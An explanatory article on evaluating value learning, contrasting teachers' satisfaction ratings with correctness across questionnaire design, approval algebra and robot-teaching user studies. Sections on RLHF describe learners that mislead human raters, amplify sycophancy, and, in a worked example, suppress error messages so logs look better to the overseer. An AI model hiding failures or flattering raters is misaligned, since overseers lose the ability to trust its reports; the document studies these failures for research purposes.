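# Teacher satisfaction and correctness in evaluations of value learning

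## What a teacher's rating measures and what it is taken to measure

Value learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system works out what a person wants from that person's behaviour or remarks, instead of following a goal that a programmer wrote in advance. The person is called the teacher, and the system, which may be a robot, a chatbot or a smaller model that helps to train one, is called the learner. Researchers need to know whether the learner has picked up the right thing, and many of them check by giving the teacher a questionnaire after the session. Satisfaction means any favourable answer the teacher gives, such as approval, trust, ease or a feeling that the lesson worked. Correctness, by contrast, is how well the learner's behaviour matches the right answer, or the teacher's actual preferences, in cases that the lesson did not include.

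In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) had a real robot arm carry a cup of coffee across a desk with a laptop on it. The robot's planned path took the cup over the laptop, and participants had to push the arm away from it. How far the cup should stay from the laptop depends on what the person at the desk prefers. One owner may want half a metre and another only a hand's width, and the robot starts without this information.

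### How the preference reaches the learner

The teacher can give a demonstration by guiding the robot arm along the whole path, and the learner looks for a goal that would make this path a sensible choice. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) points out that demonstrations have to be close to the best possible path, which people often cannot manage. A pairwise comparison is less demanding because the robot shows two paths and the teacher picks the better one. The teacher can also correct the robot by pushing it halfway through a path. One learner can use all three kinds of input. In the user study of *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), 15 people taught a robot arm, and the full method used two inputs of each kind.

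What the learner estimates from them is usually a reward function, a rule that gives each behaviour a number for how good it is. Losey and colleagues use a weighted sum of features of the task, minus a penalty for the effort the human spends on pushing. For the desk, a stripped-down version would be

reward = w₁ × (distance from the laptop) − w₂ × (length of the path).

A large w₁ sends the cup on a detour, and a small one lets it cut across the keyboard. Learning the preference means estimating the weights. With comparisons, a standard assumption is that the teacher picks the better path most of the time and slips more often when the two are close. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, write this as

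P(teacher prefers A to B) = Φ((V(A) − V(B)) / σ),

where V is the value the learner assigns to a path, σ is the noise in the teacher's choices and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If the two values are equal, the choice is a coin toss. If they differ by one σ, the teacher picks the better path about 84% of the time.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same idea to text. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers fit a reward model to those choices, then train the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. Such a project can use approval both as the training signal and as the test of whether training worked.

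### Four reports that share a heading

Papers tend to file everything the teacher reports under "subjective results". At least four separate claims go into that file.

A teacher who says "The teaching was easy" is describing their own effort, which they are very well placed to judge. "The learner seemed to improve" is a judgment about change, and it depends on what the teacher expected to see. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots early, midway and late in training, and asked how they would help. Some compared the robot with its own past performance ("the robots aim has improved a lot"), and others with their understanding of the task. One concluded, "I think the robot has it all". The researchers treat such remarks as evidence about the teacher's picture of the robot, which may not match the robot's actual state.

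A teacher who says "I like this output" is judging one thing in front of them, such as a path or a paragraph. Because the judgment is so narrow, the teacher has strong authority to make it. "I trust this learner" is a much larger claim, because it predicts behaviour the teacher has not yet seen.

The four can differ within a single study. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of teaching a household robot about someone's belongings. Participants wore the same smart glasses throughout and tidied objects away. In one round they decided for themselves what to tell the robot, in another the robot asked questions after the tidying, and in a third it asked them during the tidying. Overall workload hardly differed between the three (3.13, 3.01 and 3.09 on a seven-point scale), yet 11 of the 18 participants ranked questions during the tidying first. The preference therefore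 did not depend on lower overall effort, or on knowing what the robot had learned. When the robot announced that it had remembered an answer, one participant objected, "What did you remember? I don't know what you remembered." The study did not measure whether the stored knowledge was accurate or complete, which the paper lists as a limitation. Its results are evidence about burden and preference, but they don't show that the robot learned well.

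The gap between ease and results was clearer in *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), in which eight people taught a robot arm by hand-guiding, joystick and gestures. All eight named hand-guiding as the easiest. But on the simplest task, picking up a peg and dropping it into a bowl, the robot succeeded in 99.2% of replays of the joystick recordings and 88.0% of replays of the hand-guided ones. Hand-guiding did better on the two harder tasks, so ease was of some use as a guide to results in this study, although it measured something different.

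Pooling ratings of different qualities into one score hides the differences between them. *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) used 25 statements and merged 16 of them, on the robot's appearance, behaviour, trustworthiness, usefulness and quality of interaction, into one "robot" score. That study was about working with a robot, not teaching one, but pooling teachers' ratings has the same problem. The total can rise because the robot looks better even while trust in it falls, and readers who see only the total can't detect this.

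### Likert items and the NASA-TLX

Researchers collect most of these reports using Likert items, which are statements that the person rates on a fixed range, such as 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Several items on one theme make up a scale. Losey and colleagues measured perceived understanding with four items, including "The robot learned from my corrections" and the reverse-worded "The robot did not understand what I was trying to accomplish."

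Careful researchers compute Cronbach's alpha before adding items together. This figure is at most 1 and is high when people's answers to the items rise and fall together. The four understanding items reached 0.94. Three items that Hu and colleagues had written about recalling and explaining how one handled an object reached only 0.28, so they reported those items one by one. A high alpha is good evidence that the items measure a single impression, but not that the impression is true, since a teacher who wrongly believes the robot has understood will answer all four items in the same wrong direction, and alpha will still be high. Many studies have more basic problems with their scales. *Four Years in Review* (2020), which examined the human-robot interaction proceedings of 2016 to 2019, found that most papers relied on Likert data and that misuse was widespread in how researchers designed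 and tested the scales.

The other standard instrument is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a workload questionnaire that Sandra Hart's group at NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s for aviation. Its use spread far beyond aviation, and *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) surveyed 550 studies that had used or reviewed it. NASA describes it as a "subjective workload assessment tool".

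The original procedure has two parts. The person marks six lines, each with 20 steps, for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance, and each mark becomes a rating between 0 and 100. The person then goes through all 15 possible pairs of the six and picks the member of each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a factor wins, from 0 to 5, is its weight. The overall score is

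workload = (sum of weight × rating) / 15.

Performance is the item that matters for value learning. NASA's manual defines it as how successful people think they were in reaching the goals of the task, and how satisfied they were with what they did. In a teaching study, teachers grade their own lesson, and no observer checks the grade. The scale runs from good to poor, so a satisfied teacher gets a lower workload score. Suppose performance has a weight of 3 and a teacher moves the mark from 70 to 20 because the lesson seemed to go well. If every other answer stays the same, the overall score drops by 3 × 50 / 15 = 10 points, even if the teacher is mistaken about the lesson. A teacher's view of the lesson can also affect how they judge the workload itself. The manual's instructions mention that some people feel the workload must have been low if they performed well.

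Researchers also alter the index freely, which makes results hard to compare across publications, as *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) notes. Vanc and colleagues left out time pressure, used a scale from 1 to 7, and asked directly for satisfaction with "the achieved teaching quality". They subtracted that answer from 8 and included the result in the composite with effort and frustration. The procedure is transparent, but part of any fall in "workload" may reflect the teacher's belief that the teaching worked. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), a study of people and robots solving game tasks together, is unusually explicit in labeling perceived performance as subjective and keeping it separate from task success.

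### What "correct" can mean when the teacher sets the standard

For some tasks, correctness plainly does not depend on the teacher's satisfaction. A program that should sort a list either sorts it or does not. In the failure-recovery games, success is scored from the state of the task, not from questionnaire answers. For the cup task, Losey and colleagues similarly distinguish a robot that does the task wrong, by tilting the cup so that coffee will spill, from one that goes against someone's personal preference, by carrying the cup higher above the table than that person likes.

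The distance to keep from the laptop is a matter of preference, and a serious objection to checking a teacher's rating of it is that only the teacher can say what is correct. In the model used by Losey and colleagues, only the human knows the true weights. Wang and Fitzgerald, writing in November 2026, also assume that a person's value function is unobservable, so researchers cannot compare a learned one with the truth. If that is so, a rating of 7 is more than a hint that the learner got the distance right, because the teacher's approval is what makes the distance right. An outside expert who says the robot has learned the wrong distance for this owner is only expressing a different preference.

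The usual workarounds replace the teacher's own values with something that can be checked. Losey and colleagues chose the desired path themselves, showed it to participants and asked them to teach it. The resulting score is clear, but it measures how well participants passed on the experimenters' preference. Wang and Fitzgerald used 876 real corrections from 120 people and tested whether the learned values predicted each person's goal and when that person stepped in. They acknowledge that both are indirect measures of the person's values.

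The objection is right that no one can overrule a teacher who watches the cup go past at 30 centimetres and likes it. But a rating at the end of a lesson is normally taken to measure more than whether the teacher liked one path, and teachers have no special authority over the rest.

Teachers can be wrong about what the learner will do in cases they have not seen. Suppose the laptop stood at the left edge of the desk in every lesson. A learner that considers only distance from the laptop and one that considers only distance from the left edge will carry the cup along much the same paths, and the teacher will like both equally. If the laptop is then moved to the middle, the second learner will carry coffee over it. The teacher's ratings accurately reflected how much they liked what they saw, but concluding that the learner had learned what they wanted required a prediction about the machine,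 and people make such predictions on little evidence. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 robot-teaching papers and found cases in which scripted movements, gaze and responsiveness convinced teachers that a robot was learning when nothing inside it changed. Some of those teachers exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing for the robot's benefit.

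Teachers can also be wrong about facts. An owner may approve of keeping coffee ten centimetres from a laptop, believing that a spill will not travel further. The owner wants a dry laptop, and the distance is a means to that. If coffee splashes thirty centimetres, the rating rests on a mistake that the owner would be glad to have pointed out. Lindner and El-Assady argue that a teacher's background, as a novice or an expert in the field, affects which situations the teacher can judge and what feedback the teacher can give reliably. Their position paper does not measure this effect, but it is hard to see how the claim could be false for any nontrivial task.

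The last kind of error concerns what the teacher will want later. Losey and colleagues acknowledge that people's objectives change from task to task and even from day to day, and Lindner and El-Assady criticise models of human feedback for treating the person as fixed. This part of the reply is weaker than the other two. If the owner buys a waterproof laptop in March and stops caring about the distance, the January rating was not wrong when it was given. It was wrong only if it was also an endorsement of a standing rule, and a robot that keeps acting on the lesson will use it as one.

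The correct distance is still the one this owner, as the teacher, would choose if the laptop were in a new place and they knew the relevant facts. According to the reply, a rating at the end of the lesson does not already record that choice. Satisfaction and correctness can therefore combine in four ways. In every row below, the owner wants the cup to stay 30 centimetres from the laptop wherever the laptop is.

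| | The learner is right | The learner is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The teacher is satisfied** | Two light pushes are enough, and the owner gives a 7. Next week the laptop is in a new place and the cup still keeps 30 cm away. | The laptop stood at the left edge in every lesson, and the robot learned to avoid the edge. The owner gives a 7. Next week the laptop is in the middle and the cup passes over it. |
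| **The teacher is dissatisfied** | The owner needs a dozen tiring pushes, finds the arm jerky and gives a 2. The learned distance is 30 cm all the same, and it holds in new places. | The arm springs back to its old path after every push. The owner gives a 1, and the cup goes on passing over the laptop. |

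## The theory of how approval can rise while correctness falls

An owner who gives a 7 to a robot that has learned to avoid the edge of the desk has made a mistake, but a single mistake does little harm to an evaluation. It is more harmful when teachers miss some learners' errors more often than others', because the ranking of the learners can then be wrong.

### Approval as a mixture

Suppose a teacher looks at each output of a learner and either approves it or doesn't. The learner is right with probability p. The teacher approves a right output with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, the false positive rate. The overall share of outputs that the teacher approves is

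approval = pt + (1 − p)f.

Two learners both have t = 0.95. Learner A is right 80% of the time, and the teacher approves 50% of its mistakes (f = 0.50). Learner B is right 75% of the time, but the teacher approves 90% of its mistakes (f = 0.90).

A: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.86

B: 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.90 ≈ 0.94

The worse learner scores almost eight points higher. B's f is 0.90, but any f above 0.59 would put it ahead of A.

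The value of f depends as much on how the learner goes wrong as on how careful the teacher is. An attentive owner will reject a robot that carries coffee over the laptop during the lesson but still pass the one that learned to avoid the edge of the desk.

Individual ratings also become less informative about correctness. The teacher's approval raises the chance that an output is right from 80% to 88% for A, but only from 75% to 76% for B. Of the outputs from B that the teacher rejects, 60% are right.

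### Working back from approval to correctness

Solving the formula for p gives

p = (approval − f) / (t − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to evaluations in which one language model marks another's answers, and the algebra is the same for a human teacher. The correction needs a checked sample of outputs that have both the teacher's rating and a gold label, which is a verdict someone reached independently of that rating. In this sample, the share of right outputs that the teacher approved gives t, and the share of wrong outputs that the teacher approved gives f. For learner B, the correction yields (0.9375 − 0.90) / 0.05 = 0.75, which matches B's true share of right outputs.

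The method fails when f equals t, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) assumes that the two differ. If they are equal, approval equals t whatever p is, so a learner that is always right and one that is always wrong get the same score. Even when they differ, dividing by a small t − f magnifies any error in the approval figure. With 400 ratings, and with t and f known exactly, the standard error of the corrected p is about 4 percentage points for A and 24 for B. More ratings reduce this error only slowly, and in practice t and f are estimates with errors of their own.

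Comparing two learners requires measuring t and f separately for each. Suppose a researcher measures them only on learner A's outputs, to save on checking, and uses the same values for B. B's corrected score is then (0.9375 − 0.50) / 0.45, or 97%. B led by 8 points in the raw ratings, and this mistaken correction widens the lead to 17.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from a benchmark with an answer key, and a third model, Mistral Large, marked them. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. The judge was much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers (t − f was 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen's). Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence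 interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. Fiedler also tried a method that starts from the accuracy in the checked sample and gives the ratings less weight the worse the judge is. This method correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 15 points.

Evaluations of value learning therefore need a checked sample that includes outputs from every learner in the comparison. To check those outputs, someone must be able to establish what the right answer was, and for a personal preference that can mean waiting until the teacher has lived with the result.

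### When approval becomes the target

So far we have treated f as fixed for each learner, but training a learner on approval can change it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) apply this to ratings in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*: "human approvals provide less accurate evaluations when they become the optimization target."

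Under the approval formula, learner A can gain two points of approval either by being right 4.4 points more often or by getting 10 points more of its mistakes past the teacher. Training on approval rewards both changes equally. The higher f already is, the less approval a learner gains by being right more often. For learner B, 10 extra points of correctness would add only half a point of approval. Raising f adds the least approval for a learner that is nearly always right, because it has few mistakes for the teacher to miss.

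Selection alone can raise f. Suppose half of A's mistakes are blunders, which the teacher approves 10% of the time, and half are plausible errors, which the teacher approves 90% of the time, so that f averages 0.50, as above. If A is then retrained to produce outputs in the proportions found among those the teacher approved, one round improves it, raising correctness from 80% to 88% and approval from 86% to 93%. But f also rises, from 0.50 to 0.82, because the blunders have almost disappeared and the plausible errors remain.

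Correctness did not fall in that example, and under this kind of selection it can't fall unless the teacher prefers some wrong outputs to the right ones. That could happen if the right answer is sometimes unwelcome. If the approval rate for plausible errors is raised to 99% and nothing else changes, correctness climbs to 88% over two rounds and then starts to fall. After about 50 rounds, half of the outputs are wrong, while approval has risen in every round, to 97%.

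Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version. They take an idealised form of RLHF, in which training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr) and rescales. Here r is the response's reward and β is how hard the training pushes. For any behaviour g, such as agreeing with a user's false belief,

change in g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)],

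where the covariance and the average are both taken over the responses of the original model. The behaviour spreads exactly when it goes along with high values of e^(βr) before training starts. A similar result holds without any retraining, when a developer samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

For a behaviour that a response either shows or doesn't, the change in its frequency is proportional to the share of responses that show it times the share that don't, so training has little to amplify in a model that almost never endorses false beliefs. The direction of the change can also depend on β. Even if bad responses earn less reward on average, a few with very high rewards can dominate under strong optimisation, so a reassuring test result after light training may not hold after stronger training.

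A behaviour can spread even without affecting the reward, if it tends to occur in high-reward responses. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a suggestion from "another person". When the suggestions were right at least half the time, five of the nine training runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion. When they were right a quarter of the time or less, no run did. So rewarding correctness instead of approval is not a complete protection if agreeing with people is usually a good way to be correct during training. The underlying equation, from evolutionary biology, accounts for changes from one training step to the next but does not forecast them.

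In RLHF, the learner usually trains on a reward model's imitation of human ratings, so Wen and colleagues separate correctness, human ratings and the training reward. A learner can score well on the reward model with outputs that any person would reject, and in that case the teacher's disapproval reveals the problem. Approval is misleading when the reward model has learned the same weaknesses that people have.

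### Teachers who see only part of what the learner does

One cause of a high f is that the teacher doesn't see everything. A software assistant may run hundreds of commands, and the user rates the short log it leaves. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) works out what RLHF produces in this situation.

In this theory, the learner sees the full state of the world, while the teacher sees only observations, such as the log, which the state fully determines. The teacher forms a belief about what happened from these observations, then compares pairs of them and prefers the one with the higher expected value under that belief, making random errors that follow a known pattern. The reward-learning method treats the teacher as someone who saw the full state. Given unlimited comparisons, RLHF therefore favours whichever learner looks best to the teacher on average.

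Each course of events has a true value and an apparent value, the one the teacher would expect from the observations. The overestimate is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true one, or zero if it doesn't, and the underestimate is the reverse. Lang and colleagues use these to define two failures, both relative to the best possible learner:

- Deceptive inflation: the average overestimate is higher, and the learner looks better to the teacher.
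- Overjustification: the average underestimate is lower, and the learner's true value is lower. It gives up real value to make a good impression.

Neither definition mentions intention. The main theorem covers cases in which the learner RLHF selects is not optimal under the teacher's true values and the truly optimal learner does not look best. The selected learner must then show at least one of the two failures. A learner's average apparent value minus its average true value equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. This difference is larger for the selected learner than for the truly optimal one, because the selected learner looks better and is worse. It must therefore have a higher average overestimate, a lower average underestimate, or both.

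In the running example, an assistant installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point, and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. Success adds 10 points, a failure that appears in the log subtracts 5, and a failure that the assistant hides by suppressing the error message subtracts 6. If the log shows only the drivers, the assistant either stopped there or hid a failure. The teacher's suspicion is the probability they assign to a hidden failure.

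| What the assistant does after the drivers | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| **CUDA works 50% of the time, suspicion 50%** | | |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and suppresses errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| **CUDA works 10% of the time, suspicion 90%** | | |
| Stops | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and suppresses errors | −3.4 | −2.9 |

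With even odds, the best policy is to try CUDA and log any errors. But the teacher scores a logged failure at −4. When the log is silent, the teacher thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped (1) or hidden a failure (−5), which averages −2. Suppressing errors therefore looks better to the teacher, so RLHF selects it. This is deceptive inflation, with the teacher overestimating the result by 1.5 points on average.

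When CUDA works only one time in ten, the assistant should stop after the drivers, but a very suspicious teacher takes a log that ends there for a cover-up. RLHF therefore selects the assistant that tries CUDA and logs everything, which loses 2.5 points on average when stopping would have earned 1. This failure is called overjustification, and it leaves the teacher worse off even though the teacher's picture of the assistant is accurate. In the approval formula, suppressing errors raises f, while the damage here comes from a low t, because the teacher tends to reject the right choice.

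In the first case, RLHF selects honest logging once the teacher's suspicion exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. In the second case, no level of suspicion solves the problem, because RLHF selects hidden errors below that threshold and the pointless attempt above it. Telling teachers to be more sceptical is therefore not a general solution.

A better approach might be to build the teacher's limited view into the learning method. Lang and colleagues tried this on four small cases with a simulated teacher whose beliefs the method knew exactly. The method found the best policy in three, once by what they consider luck. In the fourth, the even-odds case, the learned policy still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to suppress errors, so the teacher's choices don't show how much they would mind the suppression. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior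 for Scalable Oversight* (2025) discusses the simpler change of training the reward model only on what the teacher saw, so that it doesn't link the teacher's approval to events the teacher didn't know about.

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong, since people do not calculate expected values over every possible sequence of events. They consider their model of the teacher optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. That is plausible for careless or hurried teachers, but the model is pessimistic in assuming that the teacher's suspicion stays fixed while the learner changes. A real user who finds one suppressed error will read the next silent log differently. If the teacher reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the learner behaves, apparent and true value are equal on average and the problem disappears.

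### What only experiments can settle

The theorem applies to the learner that looks best to teachers after unlimited feedback, and does not establish how close ordinary training comes to it. The approval formula does not fix the size of f either, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If teachers caught at least 95% of the mistakes of both learners in the opening example, B's approval could not exceed 73% and A's could not drop below 76%. The ratings would then rank them correctly, and the problem would be only theoretical. The case against relying on ratings therefore depends on how large f is for real teachers and whether training on approval raises it. Wen and colleagues measured f before and after RLHF and found that it was already large before training and rose afterward.

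## User studies in which people teach robots and rate the result

Studies of people teaching robots rarely measure the false positive rate. Researchers usually compare two versions of a learner and ask participants to rate the teaching, and some also score what each version learned. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review of preference-based learning from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than themselves.

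### Easy questions and a choice between two results

An early study set a pattern that others still follow. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, had robots learn a reward function from pairwise comparisons. A popular way of choosing which two paths to show, called volume removal, looks for the pair whose answer should rule out the most candidate reward functions. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, by the formula this method uses, two identical paths make a perfect question, although the answer is worthless. In practice the search usually settles on something better than that, but the two paths can still be almost impossible to tell apart. Their alternative picks the pair with the highest information gain:

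information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the person's weights),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is high when the robot can't predict the answer. The second is low when people would be sure of their answer, whatever their preferences are.

Easier questions should also help the robot learn more correctly, because people make more mistakes on hard questions and the robot learns from those mistakes. Simulated users, whose true weights the researchers knew, gave fewer wrong answers under the new method, and the robot learned faster in all four test tasks.

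The human study relied entirely on the teachers' own judgments. Fifteen people taught two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing objects into baskets, and 12 taught a real Fetch robot, which has a single arm on a mobile base. They answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. After each question they rated the statement "It was easy to choose between the trajectories that the robot showed me" from 1 to 7. Teachers rated the new method's questions as easier in all three settings (two-sample t-test, p < 0.005).

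After the two simulated tasks, participants also watched one path from each learned reward function and rated the statement "Trajectory A better aligns with my preferences than trajectory B." On average they favoured the new method (one-sample t-test, p < 0.05). This is much better evidence of correctness than the ease ratings, because people were judging what the learner had produced. But the rating only compares the two paths, and a person can strongly prefer A when both are wrong. Path A, as the paper describes it, was also the new method's path, so participants who tend to agree with statements would have raised its score. The researchers skipped this step on the Fetch robot because computing the best path would have taken too long, so the evidence from people who taught the real robot concerns only how easy the questions were.

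### Ratings before and after the robot shows what it learned

Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, studied how a robot's informative questions can mislead people about what it has already learned. Suppose a robot knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. To learn about height, it may show two paths that differ in height, one of which fails to stack the dishes, and the person watching concludes that the robot is confused about stacking too. They designed questions that gather information and also reveal what the robot already knows, and compared them with questions chosen only to gather information.

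Ten people taught a Fetch arm three tasks with both versions, answering eight questions each time. They then rated how easy the questions were, whether the robot had improved, whether its questions revealed what it had learned, and whether it focused on particular parts of the task. The robot played back the path it had learned only after these ratings, and participants then rated how well the path matched their preferences.

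Before the playback, the revealing version scored higher on ease, revealing and focus (p < 0.01 for each, in an analysis of variance). After it, ratings of the learned behaviour did not differ significantly between versions (F(1,78) = 1.44, p = 0.233). A survey that ended before the playback would therefore have clearly favoured the revealing version. The early ratings were valid as descriptions of the questions, but they did not indicate which version had learned more.

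The early measure closest to a claim about correctness was a scale on improvement. It paired "The robot learned from my answers and improved" with the reverse-scored "The robot kept asking things I thought it already knew." Answers to the two were too inconsistent to combine (Cronbach's alpha was 0.25), so the researchers left the scale out of their tests. They suggest that participants interpreted the statements in different ways. Another possible reason is that both statements can be true, since a robot that chooses questions only for the information they provide can learn quickly while seeming to ask about things it already knows.

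From the result after the playback, the researchers conclude that both versions successfully learned people's preferences, but a p-value of 0.233 from ten people shows only that the study did not detect a difference. The test's 78 error degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis treated several ratings from one person as if they came from different people. That usually makes p-values too small, so the significant results before the playback call for caution. The study's objective measure doesn't establish whether the robot learned the right preference either, because it compares the paths in the robot's questions with the path the robot ended up learning. A robot that had settled on the wrong preference and kept asking about similar paths would score well.

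A follow-up with ten new people came closer to checking the teachers' beliefs. In one task the robot had three preferences to learn: which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on, and whether to place it at the front or back. The researchers prevented it from learning the cup preference. After 12 questions, teachers of the information-only version were unsure whether the robot had learned each of the three. They did not notice that it could not learn the cup preference, and they underestimated how well it had learned the other two. Teachers of the revealing version judged all three correctly, and the difference between the two groups' ratings was significant (p < 0.001).

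In the other task, participants could stop teaching and deploy the robot when they thought it was ready. Habibian and colleagues compared this decision with regret, which is the reward lost by following the learned reward function instead of the true one. Regret typically fell below the researchers' threshold after two to four questions. With the revealing version, people deployed the robot after about six questions. With the other version, they answered all 12 and never deployed it. Low confidence can therefore be as misleading as high confidence, and using readiness to deploy as the measure of learning would have wrongly suggested that the robot hadn't learned the task. For one participant, who changed preferences several times, it wasn't clear when the robot was ready.

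### The gap between belief and performance

Dallas and colleagues propose using the gap between what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned as a diagnostic. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) had already measured that gap in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*. They converted each teacher's rating of how well the learner had understood a rule to a scale from 0 to 1, then subtracted the learner's actual performance on that rule. A positive result means the teacher overestimated the learner.

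The 87 online participants taught a virtual character to sort objects into three bins, using rules the researchers had assigned. An object on the inner ring of the display belonged in the nearest bin, and one on the outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. Everyone taught first without feedback and then with feedback, where the character moved towards the bin it predicted before the teacher showed it the right one. Each participant taught one of three learners: one with no initial bias, one that strongly favoured the nearest bin, and one that could not take shape into account and so could never learn the rule for the outer ring.

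Feedback changed the gap by different amounts for the three learners (F(2,84) = 19.78, p < 0.0001 for the outer rule; F(2,84) = 4.51, p = 0.013 for the inner one). The relation between ratings and performance also depended on the learner:

- For the unbiased learner, teachers became more confident that it had learned both rules (p = 0.004 for each), but its performance did not change. They had been underestimating it.
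- For the learner that favoured the nearest bin, performance improved, because teachers saw where it was going wrong and gave it more examples from the outer ring.
- For the learner that could not use shape, teachers became less confident about the outer rule (p = 0.0003), and rightly so. They were also less happy to teach it again (p = 0.0011).

In the last case, teachers were less happy to teach the learner again when they could see its mistakes than when they could not. The drop could have other causes. Teachers gave this learner more examples once they could see its mistakes, its final performance was somewhat worse, and the round with feedback always came second. Even so, a researcher who relied on the "happy to teach again" item would have concluded that feedback was a bad idea, although it had corrected a serious misunderstanding.

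In another comparison with a similar result, some participants saw a character that moved at a constant speed, while others saw one whose speed showed how confident it was. Those who saw the constant speed found it easier to know when to stop teaching (p = 0.0059) and were happier to teach again (p = 0.02). The learners in both groups performed about equally well, but teachers who saw the constant speed tended to overestimate how well their learner had learned the outer rule. Huang and colleagues suggest that the simpler signal was easier to reason about.

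They then repeated the task in person with 17 students and a PR2, a two-armed research robot that gave feedback by looking at the bin it expected. Nine students worked out what the gaze meant. For them, the gap narrowed on the inner rule and the robot learned more. The other eight thought the robot was watching the object or nodding, and neither its learning nor the accuracy of their beliefs improved. But these eight said the gaze made it easier to tell what the robot knew (F(1,7) = 5.64, p = 0.049) and when to stop teaching (F(1,7) = 6.66, p = 0.036). With so few people and p-values this close to 0.05, the finding is fragile, and practice could explain some of it. If it holds up, people can feel they understand a learner better even when they have misread it.

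A rating of 6 out of 7 becomes 0.83 on the new scale, but someone who gives a 6 isn't necessarily claiming that the learner will be right 83% of the time. The size of the gap is therefore harder to interpret than how the gap changes from one condition to another.

### Studies that also score the learner

Several recent studies report a workload or ease rating alongside an objective score, and in most of their comparisons the two improve together. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world where an agent has to find food and water. The right choice was the function that better matched the wishes of a "domain expert", represented by a ranking of 12 paths that the researchers had generated from the task's own scoring rule. Each participant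 worked in three conditions: with the reward functions alone, with an added alignment score showing how closely each function agreed with the expert's ranking, and with both the score and a chart. The researchers judged the choices by training agents on the reward functions and comparing the agents' performance.

Participants picked the better reward function 65% of the time when given the reward functions alone, 93% when also given the alignment score (Wilcoxon signed-rank test, p = 0.01), and 95% when given the chart as well (p = 0.006). Workload fell from 3.19 on a seven-point scale to 1.96 with the score (paired t-test, p = 0.003) and 1.83 with both the score and the chart (Wilcoxon, p = 0.02). Both improvements are unsurprising because the alignment score gave participants much of the answer. Participants were also not teaching their own preferences, so they were rating the work of interpreting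 someone else's.

The results for individuals were more mixed. Three people chose perfectly without any help. Six others spent more time when they had no alignment score and still chose worse. The paper gives each person's success rates and times but doesn't connect them to that person's workload.

A second study in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a harder task. Eleven practitioners adjusted eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land on a pad. The expert was one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. All participants saw the total reward their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the alignment score. The researchers then trained agents on each person's final weights and tested them in 125 landings.

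Agents landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the alignment score and 20% of the time in the control group (Mann–Whitney U = 24.5, p = 0.042). Average workload was 2.81 in the group with the score and 4.07 in the control group (t = −2.64, p = 0.018). The tests were one-sided, and a two-sided test of the landing result would give a p-value of about 0.08. The control group's 20% average comes from one of its five participants, whose agent landed on the pad 99% of the time. The other four produced agents that never landed there.

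Participants filled in the workload questionnaire immediately after adjusting the weights, before anyone had trained an agent on them. The group with the alignment score rated its own performance as more successful, but its members had not seen any landings that resulted from their work. They had to judge by what was on the screen, including the alignment score, which was an imperfect guide. An agent later trained on the weights of one participant, who finished with a score of 0.62, landed on the pad every time, while the agent of another, who reached 0.73, did so in only 17% of landings.

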